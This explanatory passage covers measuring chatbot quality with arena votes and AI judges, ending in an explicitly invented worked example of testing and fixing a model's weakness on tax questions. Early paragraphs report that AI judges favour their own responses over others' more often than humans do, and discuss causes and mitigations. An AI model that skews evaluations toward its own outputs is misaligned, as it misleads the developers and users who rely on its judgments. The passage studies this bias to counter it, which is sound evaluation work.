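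General-purpose chatbots can also act as judges, although Arena found its text reward model 8–10% more accurate than judges such as GPT-5 at predicting votes. In September 2026 Arena reported that these judges are biased toward their own responses, preferring them 70% more often than humans do.

The 70% figure is an increase over how often people choose the judge's answers, not the share of battles in which the judge chooses them. If people preferred a model's answers in 40% of battles, that model, as a judge with this bias, would prefer them in 40% × 1.7 = 68%. Comparing judges with people avoids treating a judge's choice of its own answer as bias when people also find that answer better.

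The figure doesn't show why the judge differs from people. The judge may recognize its own writing, or it may favor detailed tables both when it judges and when it writes. Running other AI judges on the same battles helps to separate these causes. If they chose the model's answers 60% of the time, most of the gap between 40% and 68% would come from a preference that AI judges share, and only the last 8 points would be specific to the model judging itself.

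Some apparent self-preference also comes from the judge's own mistakes. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, found that much of the judges' self-preference was justified because their own answers were better. Harmful self-preference appeared when the judge's own answer was wrong. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a judge may also choose badly on such questions whoever wrote the answers, because it can't identify the correct one.

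A developer can reduce self-preference by using judge models from other companies. *Decentralized Arena* (2026) has many models judge one another, and its ranking of 66 models reached up to 97% correlation with human judgments. Using many judges dilutes their individual biases but not those they share, such as a preference for long answers. Self-preference is less of a risk when comparing two versions of the same model, since the judge is related to both or to neither. The developer should still collect a few hundred human votes on the same answers to see whether people agree with the judges.

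### An example from start to finish

This invented example combines several of these designs. A company's chatbot wins 50% of its decisive votes overall against a fixed group of rivals. The company has 600 decisive votes in each of 20 topics. On tax questions, the chatbot wins only 44% of them, or 264 of 600.

**Retesting the drop.** The z-score is −2.9, just short of the Bonferroni threshold of 3.0 for 20 topics. Because the worst of 20 results tends to exaggerate a weakness, the company plans for a win rate of 45%, which takes about 780 decisive votes to detect. It collects about 1,100 new battles on tax questions against the same rivals. The model wins 364 of the 800 decisive battles, or 45.5%. The interval runs from 42% to 49%, so the weakness is real.

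The company draws 120 losses and 120 wins at random from the new votes. Two tax advisers read the model's answers without knowing which ones won, and mark the faults in each.

| Fault | In 120 losses | In 120 wins |
|---|---|---|
| Tax rates from the wrong year | 36 | 10 |
| No question about the user's country | 30 | 27 |
| Long disclaimer | 18 | 17 |
| Arithmetic error | 12 | 8 |

The advisers agree about the tax rates in 226 of the 240 answers, or 94%. They would agree on 68.5% by chance, because both rarely mark the fault. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance and equals (0.942 − 0.685) / (1 − 0.685) = 0.81, which is high. They settle the other 14 cases by discussion.

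Wrong tax rates are much more common in losses than in wins. If the percentages hold for all 800 votes, about 160 answers had this fault and only 30 of them won. About 334 of the other 640 won, or 52%, so fixing the tax rates might remove the whole deficit. This assumes that the corrected answers would do as well as the others, which may be too optimistic if people notice wrong rates mainly on difficult questions.

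The company trains the model on 3,000 new examples that show it establishing the tax year and looking up the current rates. None of the prompts come from the earlier battles. On 500 unused tax questions, the number of answers with rates from the wrong year falls from 100 to 20. The training reduced the error as intended, but the company doesn't yet know whether people prefer the new answers.

The company compares the old and new versions on tax questions. The old version uses the wrong rates in 20% of battles. If the new version wins 80% of those and half of the rest, it should win 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 50% = 56% of decisive votes. Detecting this lead takes about 540 decisive votes. The company collects 1,070 battles to allow for 44% ties, the rate between versions of the same model in Arena's older data. The new version wins 336 of the 600 decisive votes, or 56%, with an interval from 52% to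 60%.

**Comparing the versions on other topics.** The company also wants to rule out a loss of more than 2 percentage points on the other 19 topics, which would put the new version's win rate against the old one below 48%. If the two versions are equally good, this takes about 4,900 decisive votes, which come from about 8,750 battles. The new version wins 2,475 of the 4,900, or 50.5%, and the interval runs from 49.1% to 51.9%.

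The three rounds of voting take about 10,900 battles, or roughly 550 hours of voters' time at three minutes each. Four fifths of that time goes to checking that the fix didn't make the model worse on other topics. An AI judge could check those topics first, so the company would need human votes mainly where its results show a loss.

The average can still hide damage to a single topic, since each of the 19 topics has only about 258 votes. The new version wins 112 of the votes on payroll questions, or 43%. One such result among 19 topics could easily be chance, but payroll is close enough to tax that the training might have affected it. The company collects another 780 decisive votes on payroll questions before it releases the new version.
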